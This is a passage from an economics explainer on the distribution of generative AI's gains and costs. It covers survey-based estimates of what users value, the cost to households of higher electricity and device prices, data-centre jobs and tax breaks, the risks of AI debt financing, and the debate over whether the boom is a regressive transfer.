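The best estimate of what users gain comes from *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), which asked roughly 1,900 American users whether they would give up every AI tool for a month in exchange for money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refused each amount shows how highly people value the tools.

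Half of users would have given up generative AI for a month for about $11, but the average value was $124.50. Multiplying that average by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. The total was $183 billion in the latest survey, in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. The value per user fell slightly after March, so the growth since then came from new users.

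The average is so far above the median because some people refused every amount, with about 12% turning down $500. Even if AI is worth exactly $500 to them, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 average, nearly half. The survey was hypothetical, and some of these people may not have taken the offer seriously, in which case the total is much too high. If others would have refused anything below $2,000, it is too low. Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm, as The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* points out, so he has some interest in a high estimate.

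Higher prices for electricity and devices cost the average household about $174 a year, on the previous section's estimate, or $23 billion across about 134 million households. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that Americans get about eight times as much from AI services as they lose through higher prices.

That comparison overstates the benefit of the extra data centres, because people already had AI services worth $116 billion in July 2025, before memory prices jumped. The extra building accounts for at most the $67 billion added since then. That is still almost three times the cost, though some of the increase came from new users whom existing data centres might have been able to serve.

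The median user's benefit is $11.48 a month, or $138 a year, which is much less than the average user's and somewhat less than the average household's extra cost. A household with one such user roughly breaks even, and a household with no users bears the full extra cost. The median benefit is about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that income and education had little effect on how much users valued AI. But both have a large effect on who uses it. In a Federal Reserve survey that Barr cites, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with no more than a high-school education. Poorer households are therefore more likely to be paying for AI without using it.

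Falling costs may narrow that gap. If the computing for an answer cost $1.30 today and 10 cents a year from now, companies could more easily offer free users what only subscribers could afford before. But companies keep introducing models that need more computing, so their total spending on chips has kept rising. That spending has kept devices expensive, and people who can no longer afford a smartphone don't benefit from a free chatbot.

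### Jobs and taxes near data centres

Data centres bring work to the places that host them, but little of it is permanent. Brookings compared places where companies built a large data centre with 52 places where they announced one and then cancelled it. Companies had chosen both groups for their cheap land, power and fibre, which makes this a better comparison than one with ordinary counties. Employment in data processing grew by 56% over the first decade, but this amounts to only the 100–200 jobs per county mentioned earlier. Employment in telecommunications grew by 43%, though only near sites that the large technology companies run for themselves, not near buildings that landlords lease to tenants.

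Wages didn't change, but the 2–5% rise in house prices is worth $6,000–15,000 to the owner of a $300,000 house. A tenant gains nothing from it and may pay more rent, so even the local benefits go partly to people who already own property. The county studies described earlier found larger gains in employment and income. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, though these results are not favorable to them.

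States often waive sales tax on the servers and other equipment in data centres. Virginia's exemption cost an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, or about $180 per resident. If 40 Virginia counties and cities had each gained 200 permanent jobs, the exemption would have cost $200,000 per job that year. Virginia's largest clusters probably employ many more people than a typical county's, and the figure leaves out construction workers, whose jobs end when the building is finished. The state keeps losing tax revenue after construction because companies replace their servers every few years. When memory prices rise, servers cost more and the state gives up more tax.

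Whether this is lost money depends on what the companies would have done without it. Brookings found that incentives were about 2% of construction spending at sites technology companies built for themselves, and it thinks power, land and fibre decide where these sites go. EPRI thinks tax breaks still matter in most cases. Both could be right if a company first finds several states with enough power and then picks the one with the lowest tax. For leased buildings, incentives were 62% of investment and may well have determined the location, but these sites bring the fewest jobs.

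Counties can do well even where the state loses. A large campus can become one of its county's biggest taxpayers, which may pay for schools or lower the tax on homes. But the state gives up the sales tax, so a family at the other end of Virginia helps pay for an exemption that mostly benefits the host county. Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma are now reconsidering their programmes.

### Who loses if AI revenue disappoints?

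So far investors have paid for most AI infrastructure in the hope of future profits. If those profits don't come, shareholders lose first and lenders next. Suppose a developer builds a $10 billion data centre with $3 billion of its own money and $7 billion of loans, and the data centre turns out to be worth $6 billion. The developer's shareholders lose their whole $3 billion, and the lenders lose $1 billion.

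Companies are increasingly borrowing to build AI infrastructure. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) cites Bank of England estimates that the large technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings. Their total exposure has passed $4 trillion, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). That figure adds up debts and commitments rather than losses, and includes leases, equipment orders and guarantees of other companies' loans.

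The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system has become more likely to spread to others. In circular financing, a chipmaker invests in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and a customer at the same time.

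Pension savers could lose on both shares and bonds, since pension funds commonly own both kinds of investment in technology companies. But the losses on shares would fall mostly on the rich, just as the gains have. If all the shares in the table lost 20% of their value, the richest 1% would lose about $5.7 trillion and the poorer half about $0.13 trillion, or $1,900 per household.

A recession would probably hurt a poorer household more than a fall in share prices would. The Bank of England says AI investment has supported global growth, so a sudden stop could lead to job losses well outside the technology industry. Utility customers could also have to pay for unused power plants. Phones and computers would probably get cheaper, though, because memory prices would fall as they did in the last slump.

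The Bank of England thinks AI companies' demand for capital may be pushing up inflation-adjusted interest rates around the world. Higher rates benefit savers but make debt more expensive for borrowers.

### A regressive transfer or a cheap service?

Economists who see a regressive transfer, from poorer people to richer ones, look mostly at who gets the income. Bernstein writes that AI is raising share prices, which mainly benefits the wealthy, while inflation is outrunning wages. The economist James Knightley told S&P Global (2026) that the rewards of growth are "increasingly going to corporate profits" and to high-income households that own shares. Lichtenberg's *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor* (2026) reports that the bank thinks most Americans own too little capital to benefit. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) describes the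 boom as part of a longer trend, in which labour's share of income has been shrinking since the 1980s.

Some economists focus on what consumers receive, because they see investors as paying for a service that most people use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that consumers worldwide paid an estimated $14.2 billion for AI assistants in 2025, far less than the value American users alone put on them. They compare this with the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators kept only about 3% of the benefits of major new technologies in the late twentieth century.

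However, Nordhaus's finding is about inventors. The owner of an old coal plant in Pennsylvania hasn't invented anything, and a memory maker that earns 80% margins in a shortage isn't being paid mainly for a new idea. The 3% figure may apply well to the chatbot companies but much less to the sellers of power and memory, who have received much of the extra money that ordinary buyers pay.

Both groups can be right because they are counting different things. A free chatbot adds almost nothing to measured income, so a family can become poorer relative to shareholders while getting something it values. Whether families keep benefiting this way depends partly on competition. Barr describes one future in which AI becomes a cheap commodity and another in which a few companies dominate the market and their owners collect most of the returns. He also cites an experiment in which AI cut the time professionals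 spent on writing tasks by 40% and helped the weakest writers most. If that holds across many jobs, workers who own few shares could gain through their pay.

None of these studies compares all the gains with all the losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their work is not a full welfare analysis, since it leaves out companies' profits and wider effects such as the loss of skills. The inflation estimates include higher prices but not the value of AI services, and the Brookings study covers only the places around data centres. A complete account would also need to estimate how good AI services would have been if companies had built fewer data centres, which is probably the hardest part.
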